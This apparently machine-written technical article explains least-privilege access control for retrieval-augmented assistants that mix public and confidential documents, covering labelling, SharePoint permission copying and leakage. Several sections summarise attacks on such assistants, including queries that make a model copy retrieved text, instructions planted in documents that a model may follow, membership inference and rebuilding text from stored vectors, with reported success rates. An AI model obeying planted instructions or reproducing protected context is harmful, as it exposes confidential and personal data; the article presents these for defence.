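# Least-Privilege Data Access in Retrieval Systems That Serve Public and Confidential Queries

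## Retrieval, confidential documents and least privilege

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes a language model answer from a chosen set of documents instead of relying only on what it learned in training. A search step finds passages that resemble the user's question, software places them in the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Organisations use RAG to build chat assistants that answer from their own files. Those files often mix public material with material that only some people may read, and a basic search step does not distinguish between them. Least privilege is the computer-security principle that each user, program or query should get only the access its task requires.

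Suppose a manufacturer runs one assistant for its staff. Its public store, a searchable collection that anyone may see, holds product manuals, error-code lists and recall notices. Its confidential store, which only some people may see, holds customer files containing contracts, delivery records and letters. To answer "What does this error code mean?", the assistant needs only the manuals. For "What did we agree with customer X?", it needs only X's file. For "Does this recall notice affect units we sold to X?", it needs both stores, because the notice lists the faulty serial numbers and the delivery records list the ones X received.

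*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in RAG. It distinguishes private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which parties share on the understanding that it stays secret, but then treats the two together. That suits the example, where the same file contains the price X pays, which is confidential, and the mobile number of X's purchasing manager, which is private.

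### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of each document and cuts it into passages, or chunks. DocuSearch, the system described in *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026), uses passages of 900 characters with an overlap of 140, so that a short sentence cut at the end of one passage appears whole in the next. A 9,000-character chapter of a manual yields twelve passages. The developers tried other sizes, but smaller passages too often lacked the evidence for a full answer, and larger ones made the search less precise.

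An embedding model, also known as an encoder, then turns each passage into a vector: a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A vector database stores the results. When a question arrives, the system encodes it in the same way and compares it with the stored passages. In the set-up that Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, describe, every vector has length one, and the score of passage c for question q is

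score(q, c) = Φ(q) · Φ(c)

where Φ is the encoder. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the best k, which is why the step goes by the name top-k retrieval. DocuSearch sets k to 8 for files that a user uploads during a session.

Last, the system builds the prompt from fixed instructions, the k passages and the question. The model receives all of it as one text, and anything in that text can appear in the answer.

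### Why similarity search ignores permission

The formula above compares the question with the passage and does not account for who is asking. As Nouyep and colleagues point out, similarity determines which documents are relevant but not who may read them, so a search returns documents under different access rules together unless something else keeps them apart. If a trainee on the support desk asks what discount the company gives on spare parts, the closest match in the whole collection may well be the discount clause in X's contract. A plain top-k search will fetch it because it ranks passages only by similarity. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports that, in tests of assistants' stored memories, retrieval without permission limits put forbidden items into 82% of the prompts.

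Similarity search can also return the wrong customer's documents to authorized users. A clause such as "the supplier will replace faulty units within 30 days" is much the same in every customer's contract, and the customer's name may appear only on the first page, several passages away. A search for the company's agreement with customer X can therefore return its agreement with customer Y. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) attributes this to the fact that belonging to a particular company "is not a semantic property of a passage", and demonstrates the failure on 508,714 passages from 5,210 filers. Retrieving more passages (a larger k) may recover the right one in a small collection, but does not at that scale. Adding the owner's name and other details to each passage before embedding it would help in theory, but the passage would have to be embedded again whenever those details changed.

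So the retrieval system has to decide permission using a separate rule with its own data, not the similarity score. That rule should be based on the principle of least privilege, which security engineers have had since the 1970s.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". (Saltzer's 1974 wording, quoted in lecture slides by Seamons (2017), covered every program but only *privileged* users.) The principle was meant to reduce the damage from an accident or error by limiting what the program at fault could reach, and to leave an auditor who suspects misuse of a privilege with fewer programs to examine.

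For RAG, the word "program" matters as much as "user". The easy way to build an assistant is to give its search component a single account that can read every document, but this breaks the principle because one bug in that component exposes the whole collection. "The job" matters too. X's account manager may open X's file at any time but doesn't need it when asking about an error code, so least privilege means running that query without access to the confidential store.

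Two more of the eight principles apply to retrieval. One is to base access on permission, never on exclusion, so that a document nobody has labelled stays closed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of who is allowed tends to refuse someone, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of who is excluded lets someone in and may go unnoticed. The other principle is to check every access and to be suspicious of reusing the result of an earlier check, as an assistant does when it works from last month's copy of the permissions, because a user's authority may have changed since then.

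Least privilege resembles several other rules but differs from each. Need-to-know, which Saltzer and Schroeder give as a military example of least privilege, concerns what people may learn; least privilege also covers programs, and rights such as writing and deleting. Data minimisation is a legal duty to limit the personal data an organisation processes. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. A company that collects customers' birthdays for no reason breaches that duty even if nobody can open the file, while a price agreed between two firms generally falls outside it because it is not personal data. (The regulation is under revision, though EU governments want to keep its definition of personal data, according to White, in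 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.) The "minimum necessary" rule in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, is closer to access control. Under the US health department's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, an organisation must identify which classes of staff need health information, which kinds they need and on what conditions. Unlike least privilege, however, the rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and a hospital may open the entire record to the doctors and nurses treating a patient.

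### Recording who may read what

The most direct record is an access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as a list of the principals with authority to use an object. A principal is a person, program or group to which the system can grant access. The list on X's contract might name X's account manager, the head of sales and the legal group. Lists are exact but laborious to maintain, because when the account manager changes jobs, somebody has to find every list with that name on it.

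Under role-based access control, a company grants rights to roles such as "account manager" or "support desk" and then assigns people to those roles. HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of answers to common questions, similarly describes the health-privacy duty as limiting access to staff who need it because of their roles. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, reports that practical RAG systems typically use this method and cites one deployment with further rules for individual data fields. In the example, an "account manager" role that opens every customer's file is too broad, but narrowing it would require a separate role for each customer.

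Attribute-based access control avoids this by deciding access when each request is made, using attributes of the user, the document and the circumstances. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, lists attributes that should limit retrieval, including role, classification, geography, customer relationship, expiring permissions and business purpose. One rule can then cover every customer by letting account managers read the files of customers assigned to them. However, all these attributes must be correct. If the table of assignments is out of date, the rule will keep producing wrong decisions with no visible sign of a fault. A log helps an auditor find these errors, and the proposal calls for one that records the query, the user's identity, the decision, the sources and the reason for allowing, refusing or redacting.

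Whichever method a company picks, the access check belongs outside the language model. An instruction in the prompt such as "do not reveal other customers' terms" is only text, and other text in the prompt can contradict it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes an attack in which someone with no special access plants instructions in a document of low classification, the search retrieves the document, and the model may follow the instructions. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), on assistants that query company databases, also puts the checks outside the model and separates three of them: whether the user may see the entity in the question, whether they may see that area of the business, and which fields need hiding. The first check has to come early, because an assistant that responds to an ambiguous name by asking "did you mean X Ltd or X Holdings?" has already disclosed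 that both are customers.

### No reading up, no writing down

Access control lists, roles and attributes govern who may open a document. A model from military computing, first reported in *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), governs where the document's contents may go afterwards. Each user or program has a clearance and each document a classification, both taken from one set of security levels. One level dominates another, written ≥, if people cleared for the first may see information at the second.

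Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the rules in modern notation. The simple security property, or "no reading up", is that a user u may observe a document n only if

clearance(u) ≥ classification(n).

The second rule, the star property, adds the level at which the user is working at the moment, which may be lower than the clearance. Any user or program without special trust may alter n only if

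classification(n) ≥ current level(u)

and may observe n only if

current level(u) ≥ classification(n).

Together, the last two require "no writing down", meaning that everything such a user writes to must have a security level at least as high as that of everything the user can read.

The model accommodates need-to-know by allowing levels that are not comparable. "Confidential, customer X" and "Confidential, customer Y" both dominate "Public", but neither dominates the other, so Y's account manager cannot read X's file even though the manager's clearance and the file are both Confidential.

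The ban on writing down applies even when the writer is allowed to read the information. Rushby quotes Bell and LaPadula's explanation that their model protects containers and not the information in them, so a malicious program could copy a secret into a container with a lower label, where anyone could read it without breaking the first rule. A language model can do this without malice. For example, after reading X's delivery records, an assistant might put X's name into a web search or a public support ticket. *Reasoning over Public and Private Data in Retrieval-Based Systems* (Arora, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) applies the two rules to the order in which a system searches its public and private stores.

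The star property depends on labels and ignores content, so an assistant working at the level of X's file cannot post even a harmless reply about an error code to a public forum. Bell and LaPadula exempted trusted subjects because the system's owner relies on them to put information only where it belongs. A component that strips the names from a confidential passage and sends the rest to an outside service is a trusted subject, so the security of a design that includes one depends on how well that component does its work.

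### Who might learn too much

In the manufacturer's case, a leak could reach four recipients, and a measure that stops one of them may have no effect on the others.

The obvious one is a user without permission, like the trainee who receives X's discount. Access lists, roles and attributes exist to prevent this.

A user with permission can still see more than the task needs. For example, X's account manager asks when the contract renews. The passage with the date also describes a dispute with one of X's directors, and the other seven passages in the prompt come from X's letters. No access rule has failed. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure protection in RAG, points out that a score of zero unauthorised retrievals is no evidence about what happens when the user is authorised. This retrieval still violates least privilege, and it needs different remedies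 from unauthorised access, such as a smaller k or masked fields.

An outside company that hosts the public store never accesses the confidential store, but it receives the queries, which can themselves reveal confidential information. Anyone who reads "Does this recall notice affect units we sold to X?" learns that X is a customer and may have faulty units. Arora and colleagues therefore require that a question private documents alone can answer never go to the public store. They assume an outside host because copying terabytes of constantly changing public data to each user is infeasible. That is true of the web, but one manufacturer's manuals fit easily on the company's own servers, and if the company runs the public store in-house, no outside host sees the queries.

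The fourth is the company that runs the language model, if the manufacturer rents one. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) note in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that when the documents, index and model are all in the cloud, as is common, the provider may see both the queries and the retrieved passages. When X's account manager asks what the company agreed with X, the permission check correctly approves the request, but X's terms still go to the provider. Keeping retrieval and the model on local devices avoids this, but limited memory and computing power then restrict the index's size and the model's capacity. A rented vector database raises a similar worry, and Nouyep and colleagues include its operator among their adversaries as a "curious" provider that follows the rules but studies the vectors it stores.

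These parties sit at different points in the pipeline, so where a safeguard belongs depends on which party it is meant to stop. Bodea and colleagues add that if the search needs a personal detail to find the right passage, the protection has to come after the search. X's name in the recall question is such a detail, because the search of the delivery records needs it. The host of the public store does not need the name, since the recall notice does not mention X, and the model could compare the two lists of serial numbers just as well if the prompt called the customer "Customer 1".

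## How names, numbers and other identifiers leak through retrieval

X's file contains the mobile number of X's purchasing manager. Someone who should not have that number might get it by asking an ordinary question that happens to match the passage, or by wording a question so that the model copies out the retrieved text. Someone who obtains the stored vectors might reconstruct the passage from them. Someone might also learn only that the company holds a file on X, which is sometimes confidential in itself. Bodea and colleagues found that many papers on RAG privacy mention leakage but few specify which form they protect against. Each form needs its own account because the remedies differ.

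### An ordinary question

Much of the evidence comes from the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages from the staff of an American energy company, which became public after the company collapsed. *RAGLeak* (2026), which is mainly about tampered language models, gives an example in which the search fetched one email to answer a question. The email also contained several email addresses, a street address, and phone, fax and mobile numbers, none of which the answer needed. An untampered model answered only the question, but these details were still in the prompt, where a company hosting the model could read them.

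Identifiers sometimes reach the answer too, even when the question doesn't name anyone. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) describes a test in which a question about how Enron's employees felt before the bankruptcy, with a request for context, brought particular internal messages into the answer. Answers of this kind can include near-verbatim fragments of messages and reveal who wrote them or is mentioned in them.

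A permission check inside the search prevents leaks to users who have no right to the file, because the passage never reaches the prompt. This protection fails when the assistant has more rights than its user and does not check the user's rights. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

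To keep surplus details from authorised users and the model's provider, the company has to mask them before they enter the prompt.

### Questions that make the model repeat its context

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, showed early on how easily a user can deliberately extract a RAG system's documents. Their questions combined text to steer the search with a command to reproduce whatever the search returned. The command can work because the model may follow it as readily as the developer's instructions.

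The tests used the Enron emails and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, with k, the number of passages retrieved per prompt, set to 2. In one version, the text that steered retrieval was random web text, so the attacker needed no knowledge of the collection. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 250 such prompts retrieved 452 different Enron emails, and 116 of the prompts made the model copy at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from them. In a targeted version, the steering text imitated the words that usually come just before a phone number or address. Using 250 prompts, this version extracted 205 pieces of personal information from GPT-3.5-turbo and 256 from Llama-13b-chat. In a test on a smaller Llama model, varying k between 1 and 4 made little difference to the Enron count, apparently because the model copied parts of only one passage however many it received. Reducing k is therefore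 a reasonable way to show an authorised user less, but a weak defence against extraction.

The problem persists in newer models. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods, with 200 queries each. A query counted as successful if the answer reproduced more than half of some retrieved passage, allowing for gaps. On the Enron emails, the 2024 method succeeded with 88.5% of queries to Gemini-3-flash and 84.5% of queries to GPT-5.1, but only 0.2% of queries to DeepSeek-V3. However, a different method, which builds new queries from text it has already extracted, succeeded on DeepSeek-V3 97.3% of the time.

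Zhang and colleagues also found that the total leakage is close to a product:

share of passages leaked ≈ share of queries that trigger a leak × share of passages reached

Both passage shares are relative to the maximum the attacker could fetch, which is k new passages per query. For the 2024 method on Gemini-3-flash, the product is 0.885 × 0.874, or 77%, and the measured leakage was 72%. The first factor depends mostly on the model and tends to be higher for models that follow instructions better (correlation 0.58), so upgrading the model may make the leak worse. The second factor depends on the search. A permission filter sets the second factor to zero for forbidden passages, so how well the model follows instructions no longer matters for them.

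Filters that try to recognise hostile questions are less dependable. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, measured separately what an attack retrieves and what the answer reproduces. A language model that screened incoming queries rejected most of those containing an explicit command to copy, but it was ineffective against a method that asks natural-sounding questions about one topic after another. Answers to such questions paraphrase passages instead of copying them. This exposes less text, but a guard that looks only for copied text would miss the paraphrases. Qi and colleagues also tried excluding passages whose cosine similarity to the query fell below a threshold. Thresholds of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack but also excluded many of the passages that legitimate users needed.

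Extraction mainly benefits users without permission, but an authorised user might also copy out a whole customer file before leaving for a competitor. Permission rules would not prevent this, so the company would have to rely on masking and on limits to how much one person can retrieve.

### Why identifiers are hard to contain

A name or an account number is a rare string, and a search for it tends to land on the one record that contains it. *RAG-CT* (2026) measures this in two ways. One is the margin, the gap between the best and second-best similarity scores. The other is the entropy of the top k scores after scaling them to add up to 1:

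H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share belonging to passage i. H is highest when all k passages are equally similar to the query, and near zero when one passage has almost the whole score. Ordinary queries had small margins and high entropy, while queries aimed at personal details had large margins and low entropy. This applies only to passages that contain the identifier, not to later clauses of the same contract.

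*RAG-CT* uses the pattern to detect attacks, but X's account manager produces much the same pattern by legitimately asking for the purchasing manager's mobile number. Users often want the identifier itself, or have no other way to specify which customer they are asking about. A system that refused every such question, or deleted every number, would be secure but not very useful.

Paraphrasing doesn't hide identifiers either. "The contract renews in March" can be reworded in many ways, but a faithful paraphrase has to keep a phone number exactly, because changing one digit makes it wrong. Zeng and colleagues tested paraphrasing by having a model summarise each passage before it entered the prompt. When the summariser could reword freely, leakage from the untargeted attack fell by about half. The summaries helped little against targeted extraction, and the number of personal details leaked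 from the Enron emails rose, probably because the summariser was told to keep whatever was relevant to the query, and the query was about phone numbers.

Qi and colleagues report that summarising reduced reproduction in every attack they tried, but they measured how closely the answer resembled the retrieved passages as a whole. A summary can omit nine-tenths of an email, score well on that measure and still contain the number in the signature.

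### What a leakage figure counts

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines verbatim leakage as a model response that contains any of the collection's sensitive data. This definition doesn't depend on who asked, so X's account manager causes a leak by asking for the purchasing manager's number and getting it. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead define disclosure as releasing or reconstructing protected knowledge beyond what a policy permits. That is closer to least privilege, but it requires a policy, which most extraction experiments don't have. They treat the person asking as an attacker and count what the system reveals.

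*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) compares an unprotected RAG system with one that multiplies the document and query vectors by the same random matrix. The multiplication roughly preserves similarity, but it sometimes moves a near neighbour ahead of the best match.

| Collection and model | What counted as a leak | Unprotected | With projection |
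| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron emails, GPT-2 | An exact email address, web address or phone number from a labelled list of 4,576 | 217 items | 3 items |
| European Court of Human Rights cases, Qwen3-4B | A personal detail that another model had labelled sensitive | 21.3% | 2.05% |
| The same cases, Llama3-1B | As above | 37.9% | 2.16% |
| C4 web text, Llama3-8B | An answer closely resembling any stored text | 358 of 5,000 answers | 23 of 5,000 answers |

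For the Enron emails and the court cases, Yao and colleagues made ten attempts at each entry and counted a leak if any succeeded. The 217 Enron items that leaked, 4.7% of the list, were 125 phone numbers, 56 web addresses and 36 email addresses. The researchers chose GPT-2 because its training data did not include these emails, so whatever leaked had to come from the store. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is poor at following instructions, so the 4.7% figure does not estimate how much a current assistant would leak.

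On the court cases, Qwen3-4B produced 21.3% of the labelled details with retrieval and 2.03% with no document store, so retrieval accounts for nearly all of its leakage. Llama3-1B produced 32.8% with no store, and retrieval added only about five points. Some labels wrongly marked common street names, such as Queen Street, as personal information. Yao and colleagues attribute the few leaks that remained under projection to harmless items like these.

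The C4 result hardly concerns identifiers. C4 is a cleaned-up collection of public web pages, and an answer counted if its overlap with a stored text exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that gave only someone's phone number would not count, even though a near-copy of a recipe would.

### Inferring that a record exists

Suppose a competitor has a draft of a contract between the manufacturer and X and wants to know whether the deal went through. If the assistant answers outside queries and the final contract is in its store, a few questions may reveal the answer, even if the assistant never quotes the contract. Researchers call this membership inference. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains that it works because a system answers more accurately and consistently when it can retrieve the relevant document.

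In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five broad questions about each candidate document and split the answers into single claims. A second model checked which claims followed logically from the document. If many did, the document was probably in the store, while replies of "I don't know" were evidence that it wasn't. The test used logical support rather than similarity because an answer can resemble a document just by being on the same topic.

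On three public collections of scientific and medical texts, the method reached an AUC of up to 0.991, meaning that a random document in the store scored higher than a random document outside it up to 99.1% of the time (guessing would give 50%). An earlier method needed about 30 questions per document and reached 0.915. The method's questions also look like ordinary queries, and GPT-4, used as a detector, caught about 6% of them. A detector based on similarity caught more but wrongly flagged up to 88% of ordinary queries.

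This test assumes the attacker already has the document, which rules out most strangers but not a former employee or the other side in a negotiation. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) relaxes this condition in a related setting by giving the attacker only a paraphrase, and its attacks often still outperformed earlier ones. But a manufacturer's contracts resemble one another far more than scientific papers do, so claims that fit X's contract may also fit Y's. Results vary a lot between collections. Yao and colleagues also ran the exam-style membership test from *E-MIA* (2026) on their unprotected systems, and its success rate was 28% on the Enron emails, 84% on C4 and 99.6% on the court cases, compared with at most 0.6% without a store. *E-MIA* notes that an attacker can infer whether a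 document is present even if the system never discloses its text.

Membership inference is useful only to people who aren't allowed to open the file, since anyone else can look. Xu and colleagues group it with extraction and assign both to the access control and confidentiality layer of defence. If the search excludes X's file before ranking, the answer is the same as if the file did not exist, although response times may still differ. The wording of a refusal can also reveal that a file exists, as in "You do not have access to X's contract."

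### Rebuilding text from stored vectors

Embedding inversion can recover text from its vector, although some organisations store vectors instead of text on the assumption that nobody can turn a thousand or so numbers back into words. One model proposes a text for the stolen vector. The attacker runs that text through the same encoder and compares the result with the stolen vector, and a second model revises the text to bring the two closer. Repeating this a few times is often enough to recover the text.

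In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this on current commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and up to five corrections. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The figures for Mistral's encoder were 18.5% and 31.6%. Training the two models for the OpenAI encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, so cost would not deter a serious attacker.

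The health-related texts were chatbot instructions, not patient records, and their repeated phrases may have made them easy to recover. They were also less than a tenth as long as DocuSearch's 900-character passages. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly, and a reconstruction can get the meaning of a sentence right but the account number wrong. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the attack recovered a fraction of difficult passwords, which are rare strings with no meaning for the encoder to capture. So an identifier can be recovered even if it is rare, though rarity may lower the odds.

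*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that every reconstruction method it reviews needs either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. If the encoder is commercial, anyone can pay for access. The most likely attacker is a curious operator of a rented vector database, or someone who has stolen a backup of the database.

The host of the public store is another candidate if the manufacturer sends it the vector of each question instead of the words. "Does this recall notice affect units we sold to X?" is 50 characters long, and with a company's full name in place of X it would be about the length that Elaasar and Lopes tested. Sending vectors is therefore a poor way to hide a customer's name. (Queries sent as plain text give away more still: *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests what an observer can learn about a company from its assistant's web searches alone.)

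*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) proposes encrypting each stored passage together with its vector, so that a thief who copies the disk gets nothing useful. When a user logs in and asks a question, the system decrypts that user's private passages, adds the public ones and searches as usual. The security proof assumes that special hardware protects the keys while the system runs. The encryption does not protect passages after the search, when they go to the language model in readable form. A company that does not encrypt its vectors should at least give each one the same access rules as the passage it came from, including in backups and caches.

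## Splitting and labelling the documents

Every passage, and the vector made from it, needs a record of who may read it. The company must create that record while splitting its documents and loading them into a store. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later because every permission check relies on the record.

### Separate stores or one store with labels

The manufacturer could keep public and confidential passages in separate stores, or keep everything in one store and label each passage. A label here means any field that records the passage's classification, owner or permitted readers.

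With separate stores, security depends on fewer parts working correctly. The part of the assistant that answers error-code questions has no password for the customer files, so a bug in it cannot expose X's contract. An outside company can host the manuals without holding the customer files. But the system must then choose a store for each query, and the recall question requires searching both stores and combining the results. Separation also becomes unwieldy when the distinctions are fine. Because X's account manager must not read Y's file, a company with 500 customers would need 500 confidential stores.

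In a single store with labels, one search covers everything, and a new customer needs only a new label value. But a question about an error code then runs against the same database that holds X's contract, and only the label check keeps the contract out of the results. That check can work well. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested it on three collections divided among tenants (departments or companies whose data must stay apart). With a tenant filter inside an ordinary vector search, none of 900 queries returned a passage the user was not allowed to see.

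The check fails if a programmer forgets it or gets it wrong. *Beyond Similarity Search* simulated bugs in a filter that ran in the application's own code, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's documents. None did when the database itself applied the filter. (The 0.2% depends on which bugs the researchers simulated, so it is no guide to how often real filters fail.)

A mixture would suit the manufacturer, with one store for public documents and another for confidential documents labelled by customer. Error-code queries would then never reach the customer files, and the manufacturer wouldn't have to run 500 databases.

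Within the confidential store, the labels are safest in the same database record as the passage and its vector. *Beyond Similarity Search* compares this design with a split system, in which application code has to match vectors in one place with permissions in another. After a change, the two parts of the split system were out of sync for 3.54 milliseconds on average, whereas the combined system updated vectors and permissions in a single transaction. Searches filtered by tenant and category typically took 1.77 milliseconds in the split system and 0.46 in the combined one, while unfiltered searches were equally fast in both. Both systems ran on PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, with 50,000 documents, so a split system built from two different products would give different figures. At 100 million vectors, a specialised vector database would have the advantage.

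### Splitting a mixed document

Suppose the manufacturer writes to X about a recall. The letter opens with 700 characters copied from the public recall notice. Next come 600 characters listing X's serial numbers and offering a discount on replacements, and the last 500 characters are standard support information from the website. With DocuSearch's settings, 900-character passages with an overlap of 140, each passage starts 760 characters after the previous one:

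| Passage | Characters | Contents | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–900 | The recall notice and the start of X's terms | Confidential, customer X |
| 2 | 761–1,660 | Most of X's terms and most of the support text | Confidential, customer X |
| 3 | 1,521–1,800 | The end of the support text | Public |

More than three-quarters of passage 1 is public, but its label still has to be X's. The search returns passages whole, so a "public" label would give part of X's terms to anyone who asked about the recall. In the notation of Bell and LaPadula's model, the rule is

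label(passage) ≥ label(part), for every part of the passage.

This is their star property applied to the program that does the cutting. If the labels are lists of permitted readers, the passage gets only the people who appear on every list:

readers(passage) = readers(part 1) ∩ readers(part 2) ∩ …

If a passage covers both customer X and customer Y, a reader needs permission for both, because neither customer's label is stricter than the other. The head of sales might be the only person with both permissions.

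Giving each passage the strictest label of any text in it is safe, but it also restricts public text. In the example, most staff can't retrieve the recall notice. The alternative is to divide the letter wherever the label changes, then cut each piece into passages. Text can then overlap only from public passages into confidential ones. X's passage may repeat the last 140 characters of the recall notice, which helps if X's passage begins with "these units", but the public passages must not repeat anything from X's terms or carry the file name "Recall letter to X".

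A person or program has to find where the label changes, which is easy when every document has the same headings. For one of the three collections, Thornton labelled companies' annual reports by section, treating the financial statements as internal and the risk factors as confidential. (The reports are public, so these labels were only for the experiment.) Emails have no such structure, so for the Enron collection Thornton matched keywords, such as markers of legal privilege, which classified 92% of the messages as public. Keywords were good enough for an experiment, but a company relying on them would miss any email that quotes X's price without using a listed word. For letters and emails, it is safer to keep one label for the whole document unless a person has marked the public parts.

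The same rule applies to text that software derives from the documents, such as summaries and translations. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) explains that, since a release in July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label in their source data. Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a "Highly Confidential" conversation into a report, and the report received that label automatically. The label reflects where the text came from, so a harmless one-line summary would get it too. A company could lower the label after masking the identifiers, but that would make the masking software a trusted subject.

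### Copying permissions from SharePoint

Most companies use the permissions already recorded in their file-sharing system instead of labelling their files from scratch. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how to carry those permissions into a search index from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing an organisation's files. It describes a project for a customer who wanted briefings for several groups of users, based on a large volume of documents, many of them highly sensitive.

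1. An administrator registers the connector, the program that reads the files, with a permission called Sites.Selected. The connector starts with access to nothing, and an administrator has to grant it each SharePoint site individually. The more convenient permission, Sites.Read.All, opens every site in the organisation, so anyone who took over the connector could read them all.
2. For each document, the connector asks SharePoint who has access. A file in SharePoint can inherit permissions from the levels above it, which a search index doesn't understand, so the connector stores the final list of users and groups for each document.
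3. The connector identifies each user and group by an object ID, a fixed identifier from Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Names and email addresses can change, but the object ID stays the same.
4. The connector writes each passage to the index with two extra fields, allowedUsers and allowedGroups.
5. When someone asks a question, the search compares that person's object ID and group memberships with the two fields and returns only passages that match.

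The group filter in the published sample code will not work as written, because the code joins the group IDs into a single string when it stores them, but the query treats the field as a list.

SharePoint's permissions apply to whole files, so in this design every passage of the letter to X gets the letter's list of readers. That satisfies the strictest-label rule as long as the file's permissions are right. To make the recall notice more widely available, the company would have to store it as a separate file.

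### Permissions that go out of date

The design's main weakness is that the index holds a copy of the permissions. When someone loses access to a file in SharePoint, the index doesn't change until the connector next runs. If it runs every night at 2 a.m. and X's account manager loses access at 9 a.m., the assistant will keep answering that person's questions from X's file for 17 hours. The new account manager also has to wait until the next day for access through the assistant, but that delay is merely annoying.

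Access through groups is less exposed to this problem. The index stores the ID of the group "X account team" rather than its members' names. If the system looks up each user's groups for every query, removing the old account manager from the team takes effect immediately. Only changes to the file's own access list have to wait for the connector, which is a good reason to grant access to groups wherever possible.

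Microsoft recommends running the connector on a regular schedule, more often for sensitive content, and telling the people responsible how long the delay can be. SharePoint can send a notification when permissions change, which can trigger an immediate update. Notifications can get lost, so the scheduled run is worth keeping. In the project described, the connector ran periodically and the customer accepted a limited delay.

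Putting text, vectors and permissions in one database removes the 3.54-millisecond gap between two parts of the index, but not the gap between SharePoint and the index, which can last hours.

### Over-shared folders and missing labels

An exact copy of the permissions includes any mistakes in them. Suppose a sales manager meant to share a folder of draft contracts with all staff for a week, but forgot to undo it. For years nobody else knew the folder existed, so nobody opened it. Once the folder is indexed, a trainee who asks about discounts may get an answer from it, even though every permission check worked correctly. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls a "staggering" lack of guardrails when Copilot launched, with the assistant "wandering across SharePoint". The remedy is to correct the sharing at the source. Sites.Selected grants access to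 one site at a time, so an administrator can review each site's sharing before giving the connector access.

Labelling by hand has a different weakness, which is that people forget to do it. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026), Microsoft is planning a control that keeps unlabelled files and emails out of its Cowork assistant's answers if an earlier scan classified their contents as sensitive. Microsoft estimates it will be available in January 2027. Until then, a company can follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle and leave unlabelled files out of the index, though it may lose a lot of useful material.

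A correct label has no effect unless a rule enforces it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that Copilot may still have access to a file marked "Highly Confidential". An administrator has to check what usage rights the label grants and whether Copilot is subject to a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which restricts what software may do with sensitive content.

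In early 2026 Copilot Chat was summarising emails that had a sensitivity label even where a DLP policy existed, according to a Microsoft service advisory quoted by Windows Central. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and reports that the fault affected the Sent and Draft folders but not inboxes. GMX reports that Microsoft told the BBC the emails were ones the user had written. Microsoft has since deployed a fix worldwide. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reports that the company also maintained that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

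By Microsoft's account, Copilot received emails that a rule should have kept from it, no matter who was asking, but it did not leak them from one employee to another. This still violated least privilege, which covers programs as well as people. TechRadar adds that Copilot presumably saw whole threads, including messages from other people.

### Corrupted labels in graph retrieval

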